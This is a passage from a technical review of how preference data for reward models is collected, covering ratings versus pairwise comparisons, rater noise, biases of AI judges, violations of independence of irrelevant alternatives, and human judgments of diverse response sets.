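*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the opposite test, keeping the mode the same and changing the scale. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset saw a prompt with two responses. They first scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, then said which one they preferred and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

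When people can see both responses, their scores and preferences largely agree. The figure probably overstates this agreement somewhat, because an annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 has a reason to prefer the 4, if only to be consistent. Wang and colleagues had also removed outlying annotations and the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most.

Even in these favourable conditions, the annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The form did not let them call two valid responses equally good, so each annotator had to choose one, but annotators with no real preference would have chosen differently from one another. Many of the ties that Bansal and colleagues found in their ratings could therefore hide small, real preferences.

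### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Raters don't always give the same answer twice, and different raters often disagree. Any measured difference between formats includes both kinds of inconsistency along with any effect of the format. Bansal and colleagues used different workers for each format, which makes them especially hard to separate.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, improved on this by having the same 33 annotators, who were taking a graduate course in computer science, work in both formats. Two annotators judged each of 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, half testing helpfulness and half harmlessness. In one task they scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between the two responses in each pair or said they had no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev shuffled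 the order between the two tasks.

An annotator's scores and choices gave the same verdict 60% of the time. Agreement rises to 88% if a tie in one format counts as compatible with a winner in the other. In the remaining 12% of cases, the scores favored one response and the choice favored the other. This is close to the 14.2% reversal rate that Bansal and colleagues found with different workers and different responses.

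Dsouza and Kovatchev also measured how well two annotators agreed within a single format.

| What is compared | Exact agreement | Agreement if ties count as compatible |
|---|---|---|
| One person's scores and the same person's choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two people's scores | 54% | 86% |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 81% |

Changing the format altered a verdict about as often as changing the annotator did, or slightly less often. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude instead that agreement is weaker between formats than within them, and that scores and choices may measure different things. But on the full data, agreement is higher between formats. It becomes lower only after they remove the pairs on which two annotators disagreed strongly within a format, and removing those pairs is bound to raise agreement within formats.

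A better argument is that different pairs were difficult in each format. Of the pairs that produced strong disagreement in one format, only about a quarter did so in the other. Pairs that were simply ambiguous should have produced it in both. But with just two annotators per pair, one careless answer can make a pair look ambiguous, so the low overlap may be partly noise.

Neither study measured how often a person gives the same verdict twice in the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a small study, offers a rough baseline. Its participants compared two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they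 had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

A simple calculation shows what a rate like this implies. Suppose a rater has a settled preference but reports it correctly only with probability p, and picks the other response the rest of the time. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who reports their real preference with probability p = 0.8 will give the same verdict on a repeated comparison 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04) and contradict themselves about a third of the time. If the rater is equally reliable in two formats, their verdicts will also conflict between formats on about a third of pairs, even though changing the format has no effect.

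In Bansal and colleagues' data, ratings and comparisons agreed on the winner in 66% of the pairs where both named one, almost exactly the rate calculated for noise alone. Their measure of agreement between workers, which gives one point for a match and half a point when only one of the two verdicts is a tie, leads to a similar result. A single worker's comparison scored 62.7% on this measure against the combined verdict of three others. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the table by the same rule gives about 63%.

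The format may still make a difference. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' verdicts in each format, and combined verdicts should be steadier than one person's, so we would expect them to match more often if the format had no influence. The baseline is also weak. It comes from 75 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and all 75 were made by ten people judging answers about their own lives. Some of the changed verdicts may have been ties the second time rather than reversals.

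To settle the question, a study would need to have the same people judge the same responses twice in each format. The effect of the format would be how much lower agreement is between formats than within them. None of these studies did this. On the existing evidence, noise could account for most of the human mismatches, and the widely repeated figure of 60% is very little evidence of how far the format changes what raters prefer.

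### What changes in a trained model

Another way to test for a real effect of format is to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Random errors in the data shouldn't lead the two models to consistently score different kinds of responses higher. If the models do differ in this way, the formats must differ by more than noise.

Bansal and colleagues tried this with labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, because human labels on that scale would have cost too much. They trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-64, does not retrain the language model. Human workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo then used both ratings and comparisons to judge the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003,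 an older OpenAI model.

When people compared responses in pairs, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Responses selected by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people scored responses separately, the ratings-trained model's selections gained 5.0 points over ordinary responses and the comparison-trained model's gained 4.3. Each reward model outperformed the other in the format that had supplied its training data, but with human evaluators, only the pairwise advantage of about six points is large enough to take seriously. The 0.7-point difference under separate scoring could easily be chance.

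The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. Bansal and colleagues had trained one reward model to predict ratings and the other on pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry method. To check whether this difference could explain the pattern, they converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models on pairs. The comparison-trained model still led when the judge compared responses, by 47.3% to 45%, and the ratings-trained model still led when it scored them, by 46% to 42%.

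A crossover like this is hard to explain by noise or by one dataset being better, since a better dataset should win in both formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably favored somewhat different responses when scoring than when comparing, and the reward models probably learned this difference. It is less certain that the same is true of people, because the training data included no human judgments.

The effect also shrank when Bansal and colleagues retrained Alpaca on the selected responses, which is closer to how companies use a reward model. The comparison-trained version then led by 1.3 points in comparisons, and the ratings-trained version led by 1.0 points in ratings. Both leads are too small to mean much with only 553 instructions.

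Wang and colleagues found little difference between the formats using better data and a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained some reward models by regression to predict the annotators' helpfulness scores, and others on the annotators' preferences using the Bradley–Terry model. They tested all of them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

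| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The scaled version makes use of how strongly the annotators preferred one response. For each pair, ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's score and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Scaled training multiplies this loss by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one, so the model learns more from pairs with an obvious winner. That was enough to bring it almost level with regression. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters less than whether the training uses all the information in it.

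Their result doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues'. The HelpSteer2 annotators had both responses on the screen when they scored them, so their scores already benefited from comparison. Regression might do worse on scores given to responses seen alone, which this experiment didn't test. Wang and colleagues report that in their early experiments, turning scores into pairs produced comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models. They suspected that annotators have different expectations when scoring than when ranking.

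The combined model's higher score suggests that each format contains information the other lacks. Raters' scores show how good a response is on a fixed scale. A Bradley–Terry model can't recover that from preferences because it learns only the differences between responses. Preferences, in turn, distinguish between responses that received the same score.

All of these tests measured quality, not diversity. Best-of-64 selects one response to each instruction, and RewardBench presents one pair at a time. Neither test would detect a reward model that led a language model to tell every user the same good coffee joke. The choice between ratings and comparisons may affect which joke scores highest, but these results don't show that either format produces more varied output.

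### AI judges

AI judges also give different verdicts in different formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs for Bansal and colleagues, and its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of them, almost the same share as for the human workers. Compared with people, it produced more ties in both formats and fewer outright reversals, at 8.9%. In a smaller check with the stronger GPT-4, agreement was 50%.

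Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied distracted evaluation, in which an irrelevant feature of a response changes a judge's verdict. They first recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, using conversations from MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. Another model then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, and in about 9% when it scored each separately. The results were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and all four judges, which were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

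A low rate of switching isn't always good, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would never switch. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they knew the right answer. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, so that a program could check whether a response had followed them. When two responses followed every instruction and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When the same judges compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though a tie was an option.

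They also gave the judges pairs in which one response had broken some of the instructions. When the style was neutral, the judges generally identified the better response in both formats. When the worse response was more assertive, their accuracy dropped sharply in direct comparison, especially if that response had broken only one or two instructions, but hardly changed in separate scoring. Separate scoring was therefore sensitive to real faults and largely unaffected by tone.

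Hsee's account helps explain this, although it was about people. A confident tone is hard to notice in a single response but obvious next to a more hesitant one. Comparison gives more weight to features that are hard to judge in isolation, whether or not they are important. In the dictionary example, that feature was the number of entries, which a music student ought to care about, but for Tripathi and colleagues' judges it was a tone they had no reason to reward. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues more generally that reversals between separate and joint evaluation do not show that either one is reliable.

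A judge comparing two responses can also pick a winner when they are almost equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good responses to 29 tasks and score each response separately on a ten-point scale, repeating every comparison and score 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice amplifies differences in quality that don't exist.

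That goes further than the results allow, because both sets of responses averaged above 9 out of 10, which left the scale almost no room to separate them. The average also hides differences between tasks. For each judge, at least eight of the 29 comparisons came out the same way all 50 times, while in another eight the verdict differed from the majority verdict more than 20% of the time. A judge that picks the same winner all 50 times isn't choosing at random, even if it scores the two responses almost identically. Wang and colleagues' annotators also had consistent preferences between many responses with equal scores.

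The separate scores were also noisy. Yagubyan estimates that 45% of their variation came from the judge scoring the same response differently on different runs. A single score was accurate only to within about 1.2 points, several times the typical gap between the two responses, so replacing one comparison with one pair of scores would often give the wrong winner too.

Repeating the comparison reduces this kind of error. In Yagubyan's data, a single comparison matched the majority verdict of all 50 comparisons about 87% of the time, and a vote of 11 comparisons matched it 95% of the time. Removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' output also cut the rate of minority verdicts, to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. But repetition can't correct a judge that reliably prefers the more assertive response, because the judge will make the same mistake each time.

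The exact rates may not apply to the judges that laboratories use today. Yagubyan tested two inexpensive models from one company. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because they had used them to write the test material and could not see the probabilities behind their verdicts. Stronger judges may be harder to distract, but size made no consistent difference among the four models that Tripathi and colleagues tested. In direct comparison, the larger Llama model switched its preference more often than the smaller one (37.8% against 32.8%), while the larger Qwen model switched less often (32.3% against 38.0%).

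## Does it matter which other responses a rater sees?

Seeing a second response can change how a rater judges the first, and seeing a third can change which of the first two the rater prefers. Standard reward models assume that adding a third response does not change the relative preference between the first two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

The assumption is built into the Bradley–Terry formula. When a rater picks one response from a longer list, the formula becomes

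P(a chosen) = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r(y)) over every response y in the list)

Dividing the chance of choosing a by the chance of choosing b cancels the sum and leaves exp(r(a) − r(b)), which does not depend on what else is in the list. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of such choices, first the best of the whole list, then the best of what is left, and so on, so it assumes IIA at every step.

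Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate this problem in *RLHF and IIA* with guesses at a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer "dog" and half prefer "cat". If we add a third guess, "feline", IIA requires each guess to get a third of the choices. But a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to change their minds, so "dog" should keep its half, while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. The same applies to two wordings of the coffee joke shown next to a joke about a chicken.

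### How the more popular kind of response can score lower

Suppose 60% of raters like informative answers, 40% like concise ones, and raters choose evenly between answers of the kind they like. If a set contains two informative answers and one concise answer, each informative answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%. A reward model that fits these choices scores the concise answer ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, higher than either informative one. With one answer of each kind, the informative answer would score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Adding a second informative answer therefore reverses the ranking, even though the raters' tastes are the same.

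Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this for raters who are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Given enough data, the more popular kind gets the lower score if its average share of the menu is larger than its share of the choices, counting only menus that contain both kinds. In a pair with one of each, its share of the menu is always half, so the kind most raters prefer gets the higher score. The scores can reverse with longer menus from a model that already writes mostly what people want. In one of their simulations, the original model wrote the popular kind 80% of the time. By their formula, menus of four that contain both kinds then average about 66% popular answers, while raters choose those answers 60% of the time. After training on such menus, the language model wrote almost nothing but the less popular kind.

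They also tested this with real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. One set of training data paired an answer from each model, and another grouped one GPT-3.5 answer with three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time in both formats. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but the one trained on menus of four did so in less than half. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of each menu but won only about 70% of the choices, a shortfall just large enough to reverse the reward model's ranking.

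This was a single prompt with simulated raters and a deliberately lopsided set of responses, so we can't infer from it how often the problem occurs in practice. But the arithmetic also applies to human raters if they see some of the responses as interchangeable.

The reversal affects both the standard method, which uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model. Neither makes this error when raters see only pairs. Two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail even with pairs, because they score a response by the language model's probability of writing it. An idea that can be worded in more ways gets more total probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with ten possible wordings to a rival idea. In Xu and colleagues' example, inclusive learning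 produces the popular idea 60% of the time if the rival also has ten wordings, but only 13% of the time if the rival has a hundred. Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers, because long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones.

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a longer menu into pairs might help, but whether it does depends on what the rater recorded. If raters rank all three answers in the first example, 60% of them put both informative answers above the concise one, and the pairs reflect that majority. If raters only pick a winner, each concise winner counts as beating two informative answers, while each informative winner counts as beating only one concise answer. A hundred choices then produce 80 wins for concise answers and 60 for informative ones, the same four-to-three ratio that caused the earlier error. The full rankings used for InstructGPT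 avoid this error, but data in which raters pick one response out of four does not.

### Responses that the rater never sees

Even when every rater sees only two responses, the other responses in the dataset can affect the result. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to red, so blue would get the higher reward if those were the only colours.

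Adding green changes this. If the five people compare every pair, red wins all five of its comparisons with green and two of its five with blue, or seven out of ten. Blue wins three out of five against each of the others, or six out of ten. When each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by average win rate, so red now ranks first, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Economists and voting theorists also call this a violation of IIA, though here the inconsistency is in how the method combines people's preferences, not in any one person's choices.

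Near-copies make the distortion worse. Adding a second shade of green that everyone regards as the same as the first raises red's win rate from 70% to 80%, while blue's stays at 60%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies in this way. They propose giving less weight in training to responses that closely resemble others. In their test, which used language models as raters, adding near-copies to a set of answers to one prompt changed the standard method's scores much more than the weighted method's.

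### Do real choices violate the assumption?

The largest test on human judgments of language models uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes. Because voters see only two answers, the votes can't show the effect of a third, but they can show whether one score per model is enough to explain the votes. If it is, two models' results against the other models should predict how often one beats the other.

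The predictions were almost exactly right for unrelated models but underestimated how often the better of two versions of the same model would win. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that named a winner, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. Across versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times the predicted value, enough to raise an expected win rate of 70% to 76%. These versions also tied more often than unrelated models did (44% of votes, compared with 35%). This is probably because similar answers differ in only a few details, so people either see no difference or largely agree about which is better. A choice between two very different answers depends more on taste.

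This could matter for reward models, because many of their training pairs are two samples from the same language model. Bakshi and colleagues offer this implication only as a hypothesis, because Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt.

In a direct test of a third answer's effect, AI judges chose from menus of three. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) predicts that a near-copy of one answer will take votes from the other two in proportion to their popularity. With choices pooled over all prompts, the near-copy took more than that from the answer it resembled, a shift of 0.10 in log-odds. Within individual prompts the shift was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges. In the pet example, adding "feline" shifts the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" by ln 2, or 0.69, so the near-copies, which came from sibling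 models, seem far less interchangeable than synonyms.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found a shift of about the same size in a different task. It tested Jev, an AI model that chooses from a list of options, on matching bank customers' questions to the right category. Adding a category similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability and moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.099. An extra category changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, or in 15% when the extra category was a clone of an existing one.

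People also violate IIA when they judge how similar things are. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) reports an online survey in which violations were as strong in randomly generated questions as in questions designed to cause them. None of these human studies gave people menus of three or more model responses, so the size of the effect with such menus is unknown.

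A model of choice doesn't have to assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *DeepHalo* (2026) gives each option a basic value, then adjusts it for each other option present, each pair of other options, and each larger group. A standard reward model has only the basic value.

### Decoys

Adding a near-copy of an option usually draws choices away from the original, but adding an inferior version can draw choices toward it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two phones, one costing $130 with a quality rating of 40 and the other costing $350 with a rating of 60. Suppose a third phone costs $400 and has a rating of 50. It is worse than the second phone on both price and quality, but better than the first on quality. Hardly anyone should buy it, yet its presence can lead more people to choose the second phone. Researchers call this the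 decoy effect, and Huber and colleagues devised the standard test for it in 1982.

A rating task could easily contain a decoy. For example, a rater might see a short answer, a detailed one, and a third that is just as detailed but contains an obvious mistake. The third would make the correct detailed answer look better. But no published study seems to have tested the decoy effect on people rating model responses. The human evidence comes from consumer choice and similar decisions, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that even there the effect can disappear or reverse depending on how the decoy compares with the other options.

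In AI models the results are mixed. When Itzhak and colleagues added a decoy that resembled the cheaper product, Flan-T5, an older Google model, chose that product 20 percentage points more often. When the decoy resembled the more expensive product, Flan-T5 chose that product 18 points less often, the opposite of a decoy effect. The pattern was more regular in the hiring study, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to pick a job candidate when the list included someone clearly inferior to that candidate. Choosing a candidate from a written description is fairly close to judging a response, but neither study had AI models judge responses to a prompt. However, Tripathi and colleagues warn that AI judges' relative verdicts on responses can depend on the other options in the set.

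### Comparing answers to different instructions

Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) also asked raters to judge which of two responses to different prompts answered its own prompt better. The responses were summaries of Reddit posts and replies from an Anthropic dataset of helpful conversations. People made 2,000 of the comparisons and GPT-3.5-Turbo made about 50,000, including ordinary ones within a single prompt.

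Some of the new pairs matched two responses that had both won their ordinary comparisons, or two that had both lost. The old labels don't show which of two such responses is better, but raters preferred one in 71% of cases and called a tie in the other 29%. One pair matched a reply that suggested a bath for a scratching dog with a reply that claimed to know nothing about chili recipes. Each had lost to a better reply to its own prompt. The advice about the dog won because it at least answered the question.

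Other pairs matched an earlier winner with an earlier loser. In 48% of these, the raters did not prefer the earlier winner. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% and declared a tie in 28% (figures are rounded). Bansal and colleagues found this surprising, but it needn't mean that anyone was inconsistent, because the better of two poor summaries may be worse than the weaker of two good ones. Some of the reversals are probably also noise, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the cross-prompt comparisons for summaries and 69% for conversations.

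Changing the comparison therefore changes what the data measure. Comparing two responses to the same prompt shows which is better for that prompt, while comparing responses to different prompts gives some idea of how well each one does its job. Cross-prompt comparisons seem to be useful in training. When Bansal and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary comparisons of summaries with cross-prompt ones, keeping the total the same, the resulting model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by ChatGPT, was 4.2 points higher than that of a model trained with DPO on ordinary comparisons alone. But some cross-prompt comparisons are hard to judge, such as whether a recipe for fried rice answers its prompt better than a refusal to help steal a neighbour's wifi.

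### Preferences that the menu leaves out

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Some people who write to a chatbot about a loss may want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the data can show which of those people like best, but not that some people wanted one that drew on their faith.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts with four responses each. They chose three of the four to differ along a known dimension of human values, such as traditional against secular-rational, or "survival" (economic and physical security) against "self-expression" (individual autonomy). People's choices varied widely within every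 country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis may exaggerate the gap because it left out cases where people chose the fourth response, a typical answer from a Llama model.

Drawing several samples from one model adds little variety in values. Only 15% of sets of four responses included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably increase this variety. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They do this by asking the model for four responses at once and telling it that the responses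 should "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether a model could learn a given set of values from each kind of menu. GPT-4o picked the response in each menu that best expressed the target values, and they trained Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. The table gives the win rates for the larger Llama model after DPO training, where 50% means no change.

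| Target values | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Models learned much more from menus written by one model with the new instruction than from menus written by 21 different models. The new menus helped even with values that the original model already favoured, because the judge can't reveal a preference for secular answers if every answer is secular. Zhang and colleagues say that the new menus improved every method for every set of values, but their full results contain one exception, in which a smaller model that learned from examples in its prompt did worse than with the 21-model menus. GPT-4o both chose the training responses and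 judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the menus, but not whether people would prefer the trained models.

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Annotators picked one response out of four, based on their own opinion rather than a company's guidelines. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same set of responses. Because similar responses appear together less often, the reversal that Xu and colleagues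 described should also be less of a problem, even though annotators pick only one response.

But choosing a winner from a varied menu doesn't express a judgment about variety. In the training experiment, better menus made it easier to push a model towards one set of values, which is different from teaching it to offer several. A similar problem arises when annotators disagree. If six out of ten annotators choose the secular reply and four the religious one, a reward model trained on fair comparisons between the two will score the secular reply higher for everyone. An annotator who thinks a good chatbot should sometimes give each kind of reply still has to pick one, and the record will look the same as if they had wanted only that one.

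## What do people prefer when they judge whole sets?

Few researchers have asked people to judge whole sets, and their questions differed. Some asked which of two sets was more diverse, some which was better, and some which would be more useful for a particular task. These questions can get different answers, because a person can see that one set is more diverse and still prefer the other.

### Sets that help with a task

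In *Generating Diverse Story Continuations with Controllable Semantics*, Tu, Ding and colleagues (2019) asked people which of two sets of suggestions would help them more as writers. Each story had four sentences about an everyday event, and a small language model supplied three possible fifth sentences.

The researchers produced these sets in four ways. Beam search keeps the most probable sentences, which tend to be alike. Sampling chooses words partly at random, which gives more variety. The other two methods steered the model towards different kinds of event, such as arriving somewhere or making a statement. One ("reranked") generated 100 endings and kept the three that scored best. The other ("predicted") predicted which three kinds of event were likely to come next.

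Workers on Mechanical Turk compared every pair of methods on 100 stories, and could answer "neither" if neither set helped. Tu and colleagues dropped batches in which more than half the answers were "neither", which left 460 of the 600 comparisons. The table orders each pair by how much the sentences in a set overlapped in wording.

| More varied set | Less varied set | Chose the more varied | Chose the less varied | Neither |
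|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Beam search | 16 | 43 | 29 |
| Reranked | Beam search | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| Predicted | Beam search | 29 | 38 | 19 |
| Sampling | Reranked | 18 | 38 | 16 |
| Sampling | Predicted | 18 | 27 | 34 |
| Reranked | Predicted | 27 | 24 | 21 |

When workers picked a winner, they chose the more varied set 42% of the time, but they didn't consistently prefer less varied sets. Sampling produced the most varied sets, and workers preferred all three other methods to it. Reranking produced the second most varied sets, and workers preferred it to all three other methods, though one margin was narrow.

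Tu and colleagues suggest that varied endings tended to be longer, harder to follow and more often nonsensical. They based this on looking through some of the output and did not test it, but it is plausible. For example, a model steered towards different kinds of event wrote the ending "i think i was a millionaire" for a story about a pair of overpriced earbuds. Current models rarely write anything that bad, so the result may not hold for sets in which every response is fluent.

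Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, ran a much larger test with pictures. Annotators saw two grids of eight images, made by three image generators. They imagined that each grid held one designer's sketches for a project presentation, and picked the designer whose sketches they would rather show to their colleagues. Three annotators judged each of 4,500 pairs of grids.

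A computed measure of how much the images in a grid differed did not predict which grid people chose, even though this task should favour variety, since the colleagues would be choosing from the eight images. The measure matched people's choices between 41.9% and 53.1% of the time, depending on the prompts and generators, and none of these results was statistically significant.

Arabzadeh and colleagues had more success with measures that combined relevance and variety. They estimated an image's relevance from its similarity to a picture known to suit the prompt, then multiplied it by

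1 − (similarity to the closest match among the images already seen)

so that an exact copy adds nothing. The best version for prompts from real users agreed with the annotators 63.1% of the time in one comparison. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that variety matters, but the gain from including it was small and uneven. Without the discount for repetition, the same measure still reached 61.5%. In a comparison that used longer prompts, the discount cut a related measure's agreement from 64.1% to 58.8%. Relevance did most of the work. A grid can also look varied because half of its images have missed the point of the prompt, and nobody wants that kind of variety.

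In *ACCoRD*, Murthy, Lo and colleagues (2022) asked 22 people with computer science degrees to imagine meeting a technical term they wanted to know more about. For each of 20 terms, participants saw three sets of six descriptions and chose the most helpful set, making about 440 choices in all. One set contained sentences copied from papers, and the other two contained shorter descriptions that a language model had written from such sentences. For one of the model-written sets, the researchers chose descriptions that related the term to several other concepts in two different ways.

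Readers gave the deliberately mixed set a median of 10 votes per term, the other model-written set 7.5, and the copied sentences 4. They clearly preferred the model-written sets to the copied sentences. Their preference for the mixed set over the other model-written set is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

The readers then marked each of the six descriptions in the mixed set that they would want to see, an average of 3.41. Murthy and colleagues take this as evidence that people prefer several descriptions to a single best one. But the readers judged each description separately, so the count doesn't show that they wanted several together rather than any one of those they marked. To test that preference, the researchers would have had to offer a choice between one description and several.

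A better argument for variety in the same data is that readers barely agreed on which descriptions they wanted. Their agreement score was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good reason to offer a mixture when a system has no information about who is reading.

### Seeing variety and wanting it

People can judge how diverse a set is, but the quality of its responses easily distracts them. In pilot tests for *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020), people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore designed a procedure to separate diversity from quality. Raters first write their own response to the prompt, which ensures that they have read it. They then rate the quality of one response in the set. Finally, they rate the diversity of the whole set from 1 to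 5, with an instruction to ignore quality. The pilots also showed that people struggle with sets of more than ten responses.

Tevet and Berant checked the ratings against sets whose diversity they already knew. They had workers write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then choose one and reword it five times. For a prompt asking what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, the varied answers included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the reworded ones all meant "not much".

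Ten other workers rated each set, with 200 sets for each of three kinds of writing. With the best cut-off, the average rating alone separated the varied sets from the reworded ones with 81% to 95% accuracy. Raters can evidently recognise when five wordings express the same idea, and they did this much better than formulas that count repeated words.

Judging the set as a whole also worked better than judging it pair by pair. In a second test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Ratings of whole sets had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature. When raters instead scored the similarity of every pair of responses in a set, the average score had a correlation of 0.74, and the ratings cost three times as much to collect. Temperature is only a rough guide to diversity, and they compared the two methods on just one kind of writing,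 but the result suggests that people notice things about a set that pairwise scores don't capture.

None of this shows whether the raters liked the varied sets more. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) asked separately about the diversity and appeal of the same images. Participants saw two rows of images for one caption and said which row was more diverse, which matched the caption better and which was more visually appealing. They could also state no preference. The 20 participants cast 4,800 votes.

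One row came from an image generator trained to score well with a reward model, training that had made its pictures look alike. The other came from a version trained differently to preserve variety. The researchers repeated the comparison with two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, and two reward models. The table shows how often the version designed for variety won.

| Generator and reward model | More diverse | Better match to the caption | More appealing |
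|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

In the first row, people recognised which images were more diverse about three times out of four but found those images slightly less appealing. A study that asked only one of these questions would have favoured the more diverse images or the less diverse ones, depending on which question it asked.

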